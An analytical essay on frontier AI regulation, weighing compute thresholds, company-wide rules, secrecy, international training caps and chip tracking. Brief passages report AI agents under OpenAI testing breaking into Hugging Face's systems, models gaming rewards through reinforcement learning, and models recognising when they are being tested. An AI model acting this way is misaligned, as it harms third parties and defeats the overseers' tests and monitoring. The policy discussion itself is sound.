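The EU's duties have applied since August 2025 and California's since January 2026. New York's begin in January 2027. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes California's rules, which carry penalties of up to $1 million per violation for the larger developers. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), all three state laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that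 California's law inspired the other two.

The thresholds differ in legal effect as well as in size. EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk, though its developer may argue that the model is an exception. SB 53 makes no such presumption and mostly requires developers to write down their own safety practices, follow them and report safety incidents to the state.

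Both laws count compute used beyond the main training run. The EU total covers everything a developer does before release to make the model more capable, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. California's total covers the original run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other major change.

### Who can change a threshold

The European Commission can change its threshold by delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. The AI Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if, for example, its test results or number of users suggest a comparable risk.

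In California, changing the threshold requires a new law. An earlier draft of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. Legislators removed that power to meet opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). They also dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030 and raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million. The committee had recently added the $100 million test to spare small start-ups. The state's Department of Technology now recommends updates every year but can't make them.

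An earlier California bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act* (SB 1047), would have gone further by letting a state agency set the threshold by regulation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, partly because he thought a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

*California SB 53* (2025) sets a compute threshold, but it also includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that more legislation may then be needed. By default, a law that California passes in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028, as the podcast host Rob Wiblin points out in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. In the 13 months from December 2026 to that date, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 3.3 at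 the older estimate of 3× a year, and by a factor of 20 at 16× a year.

### When ordinary models outgrow the threshold

President Biden's executive order on AI introduced a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP in October 2023, when no publicly known model had reached it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the state laws still use the same number. A fixed threshold tends to cover more models each year because companies spend more and chips get cheaper. If price-performance kept improving by 49% a year, the $190 million run would cost about $26 million in five years.

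*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) projected that about ten models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and over 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast that by the end of 2028, 45 to 148 models would exceed 10^26 FLOP and 103 to 306 would exceed the EU's threshold (both 90% intervals).

A regulator can study ten models closely, but with 200 it would spend most of its time on models that are no longer remarkable. The EU has begun to face this problem. Erben and colleagues wanted such thresholds to pick out only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, but by mid-2025 Epoch AI had already counted more than 30 above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

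Both forecasts extrapolate from past growth in training compute, and they rely on estimates for models whose developers publish no figures. If leading developers get most of their progress from better methods and let their training runs grow more slowly, fewer models will cross 10^26 than either forecast suggests. Anthropic's recent disclosure about its Claude models is some evidence that this is happening.

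### When dangerous models fall below it

Fixed thresholds can also miss capable models, because the compute needed to reach a given capability falls over time. If the requirement falls 3× a year, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need 10^25 in about 2.1 years. At 16× a year, this takes ten months. By then, a new model could match one that was just large enough for California's law at release, yet be just small enough to fall outside the EU's.

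By the end of 2025, four Chinese developers had matched o1, the best model of 2024, with training runs that used less than half the compute at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. The presumption covers dozens of models trained with more compute but not these, although the Commission could still designate them individually.

How much this matters depends on whether that level of capability is dangerous. The trial with laboratory novices found no clear benefit from mid-2025 models, so followers that matched o1's abilities below the threshold may have done little harm. The greater worry is a later capability that is dangerous and whose compute requirement falls just as quickly. If a legislature waits for evidence of harm before lowering the threshold, many developers may already be below the new one.

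### Capability that the count misses

The laws count only training compute, so they leave out what a reasoning model gains from working longer on each answer. If reasoning improves results as much as a tenfold increase in training compute, as it did for early reasoning models on some tests, a reasoning model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP could match an older model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP on those tests. Under SB 53, only the older model would count as a frontier model.

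Epoch AI believes this shift helped OpenAI train GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that OpenAI could gain more from extra post-training on a smaller base model than from a larger pre-training run. The researchers expected the pattern to be temporary and thought GPT-6 would probably use more compute again. If Epoch AI's rough estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5 is right, the leading model of August 2025 was above the EU's threshold and below California's.

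Distillation leaves a larger gap in these thresholds. EU law counts the compute used to generate a student's training data, but neither the AI Act nor SB 53 adds the teacher's training run to the student's total. The student in the earlier example would therefore count as little more than 3 × 10^23 FLOP, although training its teacher took 10^25. To address this, the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation compute cost more than $5 million. That student would cost about $570,000 at autumn 2026 prices, so the rule would not have covered it either.

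Ranking two models by training compute can also put the less capable one first. By the usual formula, the Swiss model Apertus took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, nearly six times as much as the best Olmo 3 model. A threshold of 3 × 10^24 FLOP would have covered Apertus but not Olmo 3, which is far better at mathematics.

### The dispute of late 2026

In late November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for federal legislation on AI safety. On 30 November David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticized the threshold of 10^25 FLOP then under discussion. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said it was about a hundred times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models, so rules meant for the most advanced AI would also burden smaller firms and independent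 developers. He argued that established companies would gain an advantage because they could pay the compliance costs more easily.

Four days later Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and one of the researchers behind the 2020 scaling-law paper, posted that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports his main claim that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Some took far less, though McCandlish gave no figures for individual models. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, notes that the totals include reinforcement learning and other post-training.

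McCandlish concluded that a threshold of 10^26 alone may miss very capable models. Anthropic had called that number a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June it has proposed 10^25 for models from large developers. McCandlish expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. Anthropic can't see its competitors' training data but believes that it trains more efficiently, so the lower threshold would newly cover more of its own models.

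Sacks and McCandlish may both be right about the training compute of leading models, since the largest could be near 10^27 FLOP while most Claude models are below 10^26. In the LessWrong thread, the commenter Vladimir Nesov read McCandlish's wording as allowing for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to exceed 10^26. He guessed that the first version of Fable 5 took perhaps 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that newer methods might cut the compute needed to a third. If both guesses are right, a developer using those methods could match that model with 10^26 FLOP, exactly California's threshold, and any further reduction would put the matching model below it.

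Nesov had earlier guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models initially took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, but he now thought that several of them took less than 10^26. An informed outsider was therefore probably wrong by at least a factor of three. Regulators who want to enforce a threshold will need figures from developers and a way to check them. McCandlish's claim makes his company look efficient, and nobody outside Anthropic has checked it.

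The disclosure weakens Sacks' argument about distance from the frontier. If a model that advanced the frontier took 8 × 10^25 FLOP, a threshold of 10^25 is eight times lower, not a hundred. His argument about small firms depends on how legislators write the rule. If the lower threshold applied only to developers with over $500 million in revenue, it would affect few small firms. If legislators changed only the threshold in SB 53, from 10^26 to 10^25, a smaller company above it would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents, but would not need a full safety framework.

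Even then, few independent developers could afford a training run large enough to cross the threshold. Olmo 3 and the four Chinese models that matched o1 are all well below it. Some mid-sized companies do train models above it, and Epoch AI's list of such models includes Mistral Large 2, from the French company Mistral. Sacks' concern therefore has some basis, but it fits start-ups with large investors better than the independent developers he mentioned.

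McCandlish also said that relying on the threshold of 10^26 FLOP had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. His explanation is plausible but incomplete. SB 53 requires reports about frontier models, so a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP may not be covered, even if its developer has trained larger ones. But the law also defines critical safety incidents narrowly. According to the National Law Review's summary, loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury, although some other kinds of harm and deception also count. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have brought more models under the law, but this attack still might not have been reportable.

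### What California's new report proposes

California's Government Operations Agency discusses that gap in the reporting rules in its November 2026 report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists the report's main proposals. The state would set minimum safety standards, independent organisations would check models throughout training and use, and officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. According to Wiblin, companies would have to report any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. CalMatters, a Californian news organisation, adds that the deadline for reporting critical incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours.

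The proposals would regulate compute at the level of the whole company, and neither the governor's list nor the longer one from CalMatters includes a new training-compute threshold. Large developers would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share used by AI systems that do AI research, and the state could cap that share. These rules would cover a company that makes rapid progress through many small experiments, each well below 10^26 FLOP.

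The threshold could still determine who has to file these reports. If the new law used SB 53's definition of a large frontier developer, a company with billions in revenue would be exempt if it had never started a training run above 10^26 FLOP. This exemption is unlikely to apply to today's leading companies, but it could apply to a newer competitor that trains efficiently. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

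The recommendations aren't law, and the legislature can't take them up until it returns on 7 December. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through. But Wiblin notes that Becerra didn't mention the cap on AI doing AI research when he welcomed the report.

### A first filter or a measure of risk

The best defence of compute thresholds is that they can identify models for closer scrutiny even if compute doesn't measure danger accurately. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) describe them as an initial filter. They argue that regulators should then use tests and risk assessments, never the threshold alone, to decide what the developer has to do.

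The practical argument for compute thresholds is that compute is known early and is easy to measure. A developer can calculate it from the planned sizes of the model and its training text, so the regulator can ask about security and testing before the run begins. Test results exist only once there is a model to test, and its weights may already have been stolen by then. Outsiders can also check compute to some extent, for example through cloud providers' records, and a developer can't easily hide it without giving up performance. Because large runs are expensive, a threshold exempts most small developers without anyone having to examine them.

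In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for fixed thresholds to work well. Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, found no scientific justification for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 operations, and argues that nobody can reliably predict which abilities appear at which scale. She also notes that smaller models often outperform larger ones. In one of her examples, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperformed the Technology Innovation Institute's Falcon with 180 billion. By the usual formula for estimating training compute, the Llama model also used only about a fifth as much.

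Much of this is compatible with the view of Heim and Koessler, who also call compute an imperfect proxy and want regulators to update the thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), whose recommendations SB 53 was meant to carry out, similarly accepted compute as a first filter but warned that compute does not account for a model's actual risk and effect on society, according to ZDNet Korea's *무산된 SB 1047, 부활하나"…캘리포니아, AI 외부 규제안 다시 꺼냈다*.

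The remaining disagreement is about the models a filter misses. The developer of a harmless model that crosses the threshold pays for some tests and paperwork, but if a dangerous model stays below it, nobody has to run the tests that would reveal the mistake. Heim and Koessler's defence therefore works well as long as the most dangerous models are also among the largest. That was a reasonable assumption in 2024, when better models generally took more compute. It now looks doubtful for a threshold of 10^26 because, according to McCandlish, some frontier models fall below it.

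This objection is stronger against the particular number than against the idea of a filter. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP probably still covers the big American companies' leading models at release. It doesn't cover followers' models that match them a year or two later, but legislators intended the filter only for the frontier. Small biological models would escape both thresholds. AlphaFold used 10^20 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the EU's figure. Biden's order had a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but even that was a thousand times AlphaFold's compute.

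### Ways to repair a fixed threshold

| Repair | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the threshold to 10^25 | New models from efficient leading companies, such as GPT-5 | Followers who match those models with less compute |
| Raise it in step with the largest training run | A fairly steady number of the biggest new models | Older capabilities that have become cheap, however dangerous |
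| Lower it in step with the catch-up rate | Later copies of a chosen capability | Copies that improve faster than expected; it also catches ever more harmless models |
| Limit pre-training loss | Gains from better pre-training | Gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning |
| Test for dangerous capabilities | Danger from distillation, data or post-training, as well as from scale | Risks before the model is finished, and abilities that the tests don't cover |
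| Cover whole companies | All models of a rich developer, including small and unreleased ones | Poorer developers, and people who adapt downloaded weights |

Lowering the threshold is the simplest of these options, but a cut from 10^26 to 10^25 would offset only the ten months to two years of progress calculated above, and legislators would then have to cut it again.

An automatic rule would avoid repeated legislation, but the threshold would have to rise to keep the number of covered models manageable and fall to keep covering a given capability. Kumar and Manning considered a rule that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast was that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year between 2025 and 2028. If the largest run were 10^27 FLOP and grew fourfold a year, this threshold would start at 10^26 FLOP and reach 1.6 × 10^27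 after two years. At a catch-up rate of 10× a year, a capability that now needs 10^26 FLOP would by then need 10^24, less than a thousandth of the new threshold.

The threshold has to fall to keep covering that capability. If it fell by a factor of 10 each year, it would be 10^24 FLOP after two years. That much compute costs about $1.9 million at today's prices and is less than the Allen Institute used for Olmo 3. After another year the threshold would reach 10^23 FLOP, the level at which the European Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose. Epoch AI's review gives 2× to 50× a year as the likely range for the right rate, which would put the threshold after two years anywhere from 2.5 × 10^25 down to 4 × 10^22 FLOP. With the rate this uncertain, legislators could reasonably set a date for reviewing the threshold, but not a formula for lowering it.

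In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposes that developers compare their models' pre-training loss on the same text. On OpenAI's test text, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI saw models become exceptionally good at cybersecurity and mathematics below 0.8. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits that they won't cross until they can monitor their models better, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. A loss limit would catch a developer who reaches the same loss with less compute, which a FLOP threshold can't do.

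Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist and first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, answered with figures that show what loss leaves out. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the losses alongside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
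| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Reinforcement learning raised the score by 22 points between GPT-4o and o3, while the loss hardly changed. A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also warned that a limit on pre-training alone might push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can teach models to seek high scores in unintended ways. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds that losses are hard to compare between companies because they depend on the test text and on how each model divides text into tokens. He also quotes a METR staff member who was unsure about the proposal but thought loss a much better measure than compute alone, since so much recent progress comes from using compute more efficiently.

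Capability tests come closest to measuring what legislators care about. They work however a model got its abilities, provided that testers let it reason for as long as a determined user would. Kaplan recommends combining scores on capability benchmarks with direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and placing outside auditors inside the companies. He acknowledges that models have become better at recognising when someone is testing them, which makes good results harder to trust.

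A law based on capability tests still has to specify who must test. Requiring tests of every model would be absurd, but a developer who has to test only models already known to be dangerous has a reason to avoid finding out whether its other models are dangerous. Some simple first filter is therefore hard to avoid. The EU's combination handles this reasonably well on paper, because the compute threshold covers large models automatically and the Commission can add smaller ones when evidence appears. In practice, somebody has to notice the smaller model first, and if its weights are public, designating it won't remove the copies people already have.

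Regulating whole companies avoids having to guess which of their models matters. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) suggests applying the rules to developers that spend more than a set amount, such as $1 billion a year, on AI research and development. A proposed Californian ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, combines several criteria, including $500 million in yearly spending on AI research and development, the same amount in revenue from AI products, and training runs above 10^26 FLOP or an adjusted figure set by a new state commission. It adds a separate requirement about the capabilities of the company's systems.

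Spending tests would cover OpenAI and Anthropic even if every model they trained stayed below 10^25 FLOP. They would also answer much of Sacks' objection, since a start-up with little money would be exempt. But they may miss companies that spend much less than the leaders, such as Z.ai, whose model almost matched GPT-5. The Allen Institute, as a non-profit, would probably never meet the initiative's spending or revenue criteria.

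## How much delay secrecy and other measures can buy

Compute thresholds and company-wide rules determine which developers must take precautions, but they don't slow the fall in compute requirements that brings a capability within reach of more developers. Companies might slow it by keeping their training recipes secret, and governments might slow it by capping training runs, tracking chips or restricting research. Governments can also accept that a capability will spread and use the time before it does to build defences.

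### Keeping a recipe secret

Suppose a company has found a secret method that cuts the compute a capability needs by a factor of G. Outsiders who don't know the method need G times as much compute for the same result. If their own methods improve by a factor of g each year, the waiting-time formula gives the number of years they need to make up the difference:

delay = ln(G) / ln(g)

A secret method that cuts compute fivefold gives the company a lead of about 18 months if compute requirements fall 3× a year, 7 months if they fall 16× and 5 months if they fall 60×. A 25-fold saving lasts only twice as long as a fivefold one.

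*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* gives some idea of how large G can be. It covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and separates the developer's effect on a model's test score from the effects of training compute and release date. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of each FLOP and Microsoft got 60.5 times as much. These multiples include the effects of private data, teacher models and engineering skill, so the written recipe alone is probably worth less.

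| Secret saving | Delay at 2× a year | At 3× | At 16× | At 60× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3× | 14 months | 9 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| 5× | 28 months | 18 months | 7 months | 5 months |
| 60.5× | 5.9 years | 3.7 years | 18 months | 12 months |

The formula treats g as fixed, but secrecy could change it. Researchers measured the catch-up rates while DeepSeek, Meta and others were publishing many of their methods. Suppose two of the four doublings in a 16-fold yearly gain came from published methods, and companies then stopped publishing them. Followers would improve only fourfold a year, and the fivefold secret would last 14 months instead of seven. One company can't cause this slowdown alone, because the others would go on publishing.

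On the other hand, outsiders may learn the secret through leaks, staff moves or independent discovery before their own methods have caught up. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models the similar problem of keeping a model's weights from attackers. Each route to a substitute has a constant chance of success per year, and the attacker needs only one route to work, so the chances add together. If three independent routes would each take three years on average, the first succeeds after an average of one year.

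Followers can also use distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, and keeping the recipe secret doesn't prevent this. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens this way, 25 times as many as it takes to transfer much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ability. To stop distillation, a company would have to restrict who can use its best models, and would lose revenue. But even a follower who learned the whole recipe on release day would need perhaps three months to train a model.

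A delay of several months to a year and a half seems plausible for a valuable secret, and much less if it leaks early. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that outsiders would be perhaps several months behind if the leading groups neither published nor leaked their methods. He doubts that these groups could sustain such secrecy, because the secrets are often small pieces of knowledge. An employee can explain a new training method in a short conversation, without having to copy anything like the terabyte or so of weights in a top open model. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) nevertheless suggests that security for these secrets is probably more neglected than security for weights.

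Secrecy has drawbacks even when it works. Outside researchers can't check or build on methods they haven't seen, and other developers waste compute repeating failed experiments. If companies also keep their most capable models internal, outsiders can't test them. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal. One called this "a big risk factor, because there's just less information". Confidential access for inspectors and selected researchers would reduce the problem, but most of the field would still have no access.

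Compulsory secrecy would face legal obstacles, at least in the United States. According to *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), classifying AI research would be a classic prior restraint, a ban on speech before it is published. American courts rarely allow such bans. The main precedent for compulsory secrecy is the Atomic Energy Act, which makes information about nuclear weapon design secret by default, whoever produces it.

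### Why a cap on training needs other limits

Governments could instead try to stop anyone from training a dangerous model. *The Closing Window*, by Peter Barnett of MIRI, lists 15 developments that could leave them unable to do so, and rates how hard each would be to reverse. For example, governments could still overcome a refusal to allow foreign inspections, and might be able to find hidden chips, though with difficulty. The paper rates continued algorithmic progress "Almost Impossible" to reverse. Governments can't take back a more efficient method once many people know it and have copies of the code.

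Each such method weakens a cap on training compute, so governments would have to keep lowering the cap, as with the thresholds in domestic law. A cluster of chips outside monitored data centres that was once too small to matter may also become large enough to train a dangerous model. To keep the cap effective, a government therefore has to know where the chips are and slow the research that lets people do more with fewer of them. Barnett thinks that without some limits on research, governments could restrain AI progress for only a few months.

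The cap also has to take effect before anyone trains a dangerous model. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, so controlling its use means monitoring far more places. Deleting the model wouldn't solve the problem either, because nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone.

### A proposed international cap

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, have drafted a treaty along these lines. By superintelligence they mean AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, which they believe could lead to human extinction. The United States and China would lead a coalition that aimed to include every country. It would enforce these limits:

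- **Above 10^24 FLOP:** no new training runs.
- **From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP:** training only with approval and monitoring.
- **Below 10^22 FLOP:** no restrictions on the amount of training.
- **More than 16 H100s, or their equivalent in other chips:** only in monitored facilities.

At autumn 2026 rental prices, the two FLOP limits correspond to runs of about $1.9 million and $19,000. The upper limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold, and the treaty would ban runs above it, whereas crossing the EU's threshold brings only extra duties. The ban would have stopped Olmo 3, which slightly exceeded the upper limit. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty would exempt specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

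These limits depend on each other. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their peak speed perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, so a secret run of 10^24 FLOP on the largest unmonitored cluster would take about five years. If training methods became five times as efficient, the same result would take one year. That improvement would take about 18 months at 3× a year, or about seven months at 16×. Scher and colleagues use the 3× figure but also worry about sudden jumps, citing an estimate that the Transformer alone cut compute requirements by a factor of 7.2.

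The delay depends mostly on who takes part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the limits elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. A global agreement could last for decades, which they think may be necessary, but they admit that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist.

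### Finding and tracking the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways to keep track of chips. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. This could begin immediately, but only if governments let the inspectors in. Alternatively, new chips could report their own location. A chip would respond to signals from servers in known places, and its response times would show roughly where it was. Each chip would sign its responses with a secret digital key, so anyone who extracted the key could fake the location.

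New AI chips are easier to track because only a few factories make advanced ones. Chips already sold are harder to find, particularly smuggled ones that appear in no official records. Spreading a training run over many sites would weaken monitoring further, because each site might look too small to matter. Scher and Thiergart write that most of the methods they reviewed need years of research and development before anyone can use them.

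Some preparatory measures are much less burdensome than a cap. *The Closing Window* recommends encouraging small customers to rent chips through the cloud instead of buying them, which would keep the hardware in large data centres that governments can find. It also recommends export controls on chip-making equipment. Neither measure would delay a follower much by itself, but both would make a later cap easier to enforce.

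### Would less compute mean slower research?

If inventing new methods took a great deal of compute, a cap on it could slow efficiency gains without direct limits on research. Barnett tested this by counting how many of the 36 methods he had catalogued from Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 could have been developed under various caps on FLOP or hardware.

Limiting each developer to eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations Barnett studied, as would capping training runs at GPT-2's compute. Eight H100s can perform 10^21 FLOP, roughly the compute used to train GPT-2, in less than four days. Scher knows of no technique that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow innovation dramatically unless they are very tight. For the same reason, he expects US export controls on chips to have little effect on the rate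 of innovation in rival countries.

The study could have underestimated or overestimated how many methods could still have been developed under a cap. Researchers would waste less compute and could run their chips for longer, so the share might have been more than half. But a cap would also have hindered the failed experiments and large tests that the catalogue leaves out. If the growth in compute per method continued to 2028, the typical method that needs substantial compute would take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s to develop. A cap at that level might slow progress, even though the leading models of 2025 used 10 to 100 times as much compute.

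*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* points to a larger effect. If the most valuable methods save much more compute in large runs, a researcher with a small cluster may invent one without noticing how good it is. Limits on compute could then substantially slow the discovery and use of such methods. This is compatible with Barnett's finding, which concerns the compute needed to invent a method and run the first tests. Together, the two results suggest that a cap would leave researchers with plenty of ideas but make it harder to find out which ones work at scale. A cap would do less to slow progress from better data, which helped even in very small training runs.

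### Restricting research directly

Scher lists 28 measures governments could use to check that nobody is doing forbidden AI research. He considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most promising ways to find secret projects. The US financial regulator already pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. At known AI companies, software could scan code for forbidden experiments, and inspectors could work on site full-time, as they have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

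Inspectors could also examine all training in monitored data centres for undeclared methods. A secret group might still invent a better method on a few hidden chips, but it couldn't use the method in a large run without risking discovery.

Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people would need to be watched, since few have the skills to advance the frontier. He guesses that making the research illegal would reduce the total effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, a tenfold fall in the compute requirement that now takes a year would take ten years or more. This calculation is very rough, because the most determined researchers might also be the most productive.

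A secret project now needs both experts and chips, but if AI systems could do the research themselves, it would need only chips. Interviews and whistleblowers would then be much less useful, and a hidden data centre would become the main danger. The measures therefore work best if governments adopt them before AI research is automated.

### Objections to caps and research limits

Many objections concern enforcement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes an earlier paper's warning that training becomes "somewhat less governable" every year as it needs less compute and works on more scattered chips. Scher and colleagues would answer that this is why their treaty restricts research too. But secret research is harder to detect than a large data centre, so that restriction would also be difficult to enforce. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have the right to demand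 a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member state, but none has ever used it.

Critics may also fear the power such a system would give governments. Scher himself warns that officials could use the same tools for political repression and excessive surveillance, or to suppress legitimate research. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because whoever controlled the first superintelligence, perhaps fewer than ten people, would have unrivalled power. They also propose shared international control and narrow legal powers. This reply will persuade only people who think superintelligence is a realistic prospect, while the surveillance would start immediately.

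The third drawback is losing the benefits that better models would have brought, for example in medicine. Continuing to use existing models and exempting specialised systems would preserve some of these benefits. But the treaty would stop general-purpose models from improving, as it is intended to. Research limits would also block the efficiency gains that let universities and poorer countries train useful models of their own.

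Finally, governments might act too early. No one has shown that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP is dangerous, and the trial with laboratory novices found no clear benefit from much larger models. Scher and colleagues answer that nobody can predict how much compute a dangerous ability will take, so governments should choose a cautious limit. *The Closing Window* adds that there may be no clear sign of danger before it is too late to act. This is a strong argument for tracking chips and preparing inspections now, since these steps keep a later ban possible. It is a weaker argument for an immediate ban, which would impose most of its burdens whether or not the danger was real.

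### Early warning and defence

Preparation can make the delay before a follower catches up more useful, though it doesn't lengthen it. It starts with a warning from the first developer to reach a capability. *The Closing Window* recommends that governments require reports on AI capabilities, incidents and stocks of chips, and protect employees who speak out. Such rules are far less burdensome than a cap, and a legislature could introduce them within a year or two. California already has some of them.

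The developer could then give its model to selected defenders before releasing it more widely. Commey points out that this head start is useful only if the defenders finish their work before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at an average rate of μ times a year, attackers find a substitute at a rate of λ, and the head start lasts τ years, the chance of success is

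P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Commey's illustrative value for λ is 0.95, which means that attackers need a little over a year on average. With that value, the formula gives these chances:

| Average time to build and install the defence | Six-month head start | One-year head start | No public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two months | 84% | 86% | 86% |
| Six months | 52% | 64% | 68% |
| Two years | 18% | 26% | 34% |

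Faster defence helps much more than a longer head start. A software repair that takes two months will usually be ready in time, but a defence that takes two years will usually be late even if the developer never releases the model. Work on slow defences therefore has to start before there is any warning. Some of the money may be spent preparing for attacks that never come, although measures such as reliable backups are useful anyway.

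The choice of defenders also affects fairness and power. Large companies and government agencies would probably get access first, while a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software might wait. Commey shows that withholding a model can even put such defenders at a disadvantage. In his example, they need 1.4 years on average to find a substitute, longer than attackers, who can steal a model or buy access through intermediaries. Immediate release would remove that disadvantage, but it would also help many unskilled attackers who had no other way to get the model. A broad early-access programme is better if the developer can check its members.

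Scher and colleagues doubt that defence can ever be enough. Some attacks may be cheap to carry out and almost impossible to stop, and defenders who eventually win may first suffer serious damage. This objection is much stronger for biological weapons than for ordinary cybercrime, where partial protection already prevents a lot of harm.

### Comparing the measures

| Measure | Delay it could plausibly buy | Main assumptions |
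|---|---|---|
| One company hides a method that saves 5× | 5 to 18 months | The method doesn't leak, and nobody else discovers it |
| All leading developers hide such methods | About 14 months, if followers' progress slows from 16× to 4× a year | Open developers also stop publishing, and distillation doesn't fill the gap |
| The United States pauses alone | About 6 months | Chinese developers continue at their present pace |
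| The United States and China pause | A couple of years | No other country is already close behind |
| Global cap and chip tracking, without research limits | Roughly 1.5 to 2.5 years before a hidden 16-chip cluster could match today's 10^24 FLOP | Inspectors find every larger cluster |
| Global cap, chip tracking and research limits | Years, possibly decades | Nearly all countries take part, secret projects stay small, and AI can't yet replace the researchers |
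| Early warning and defences | None, but less harm when the capability spreads | The developer notices the danger, and defenders act in time |

The figure for a cap without research limits is the 7 to 18 months of progress needed to make the hidden run possible, plus the year the run would take.

These delays don't simply add up. For example, secrecy gains little extra time during a pause by the United States alone if Chinese developers are already working without American recipes. The shorter delays apply only to people who have to train the model themselves, so published or stolen weights would end them early.
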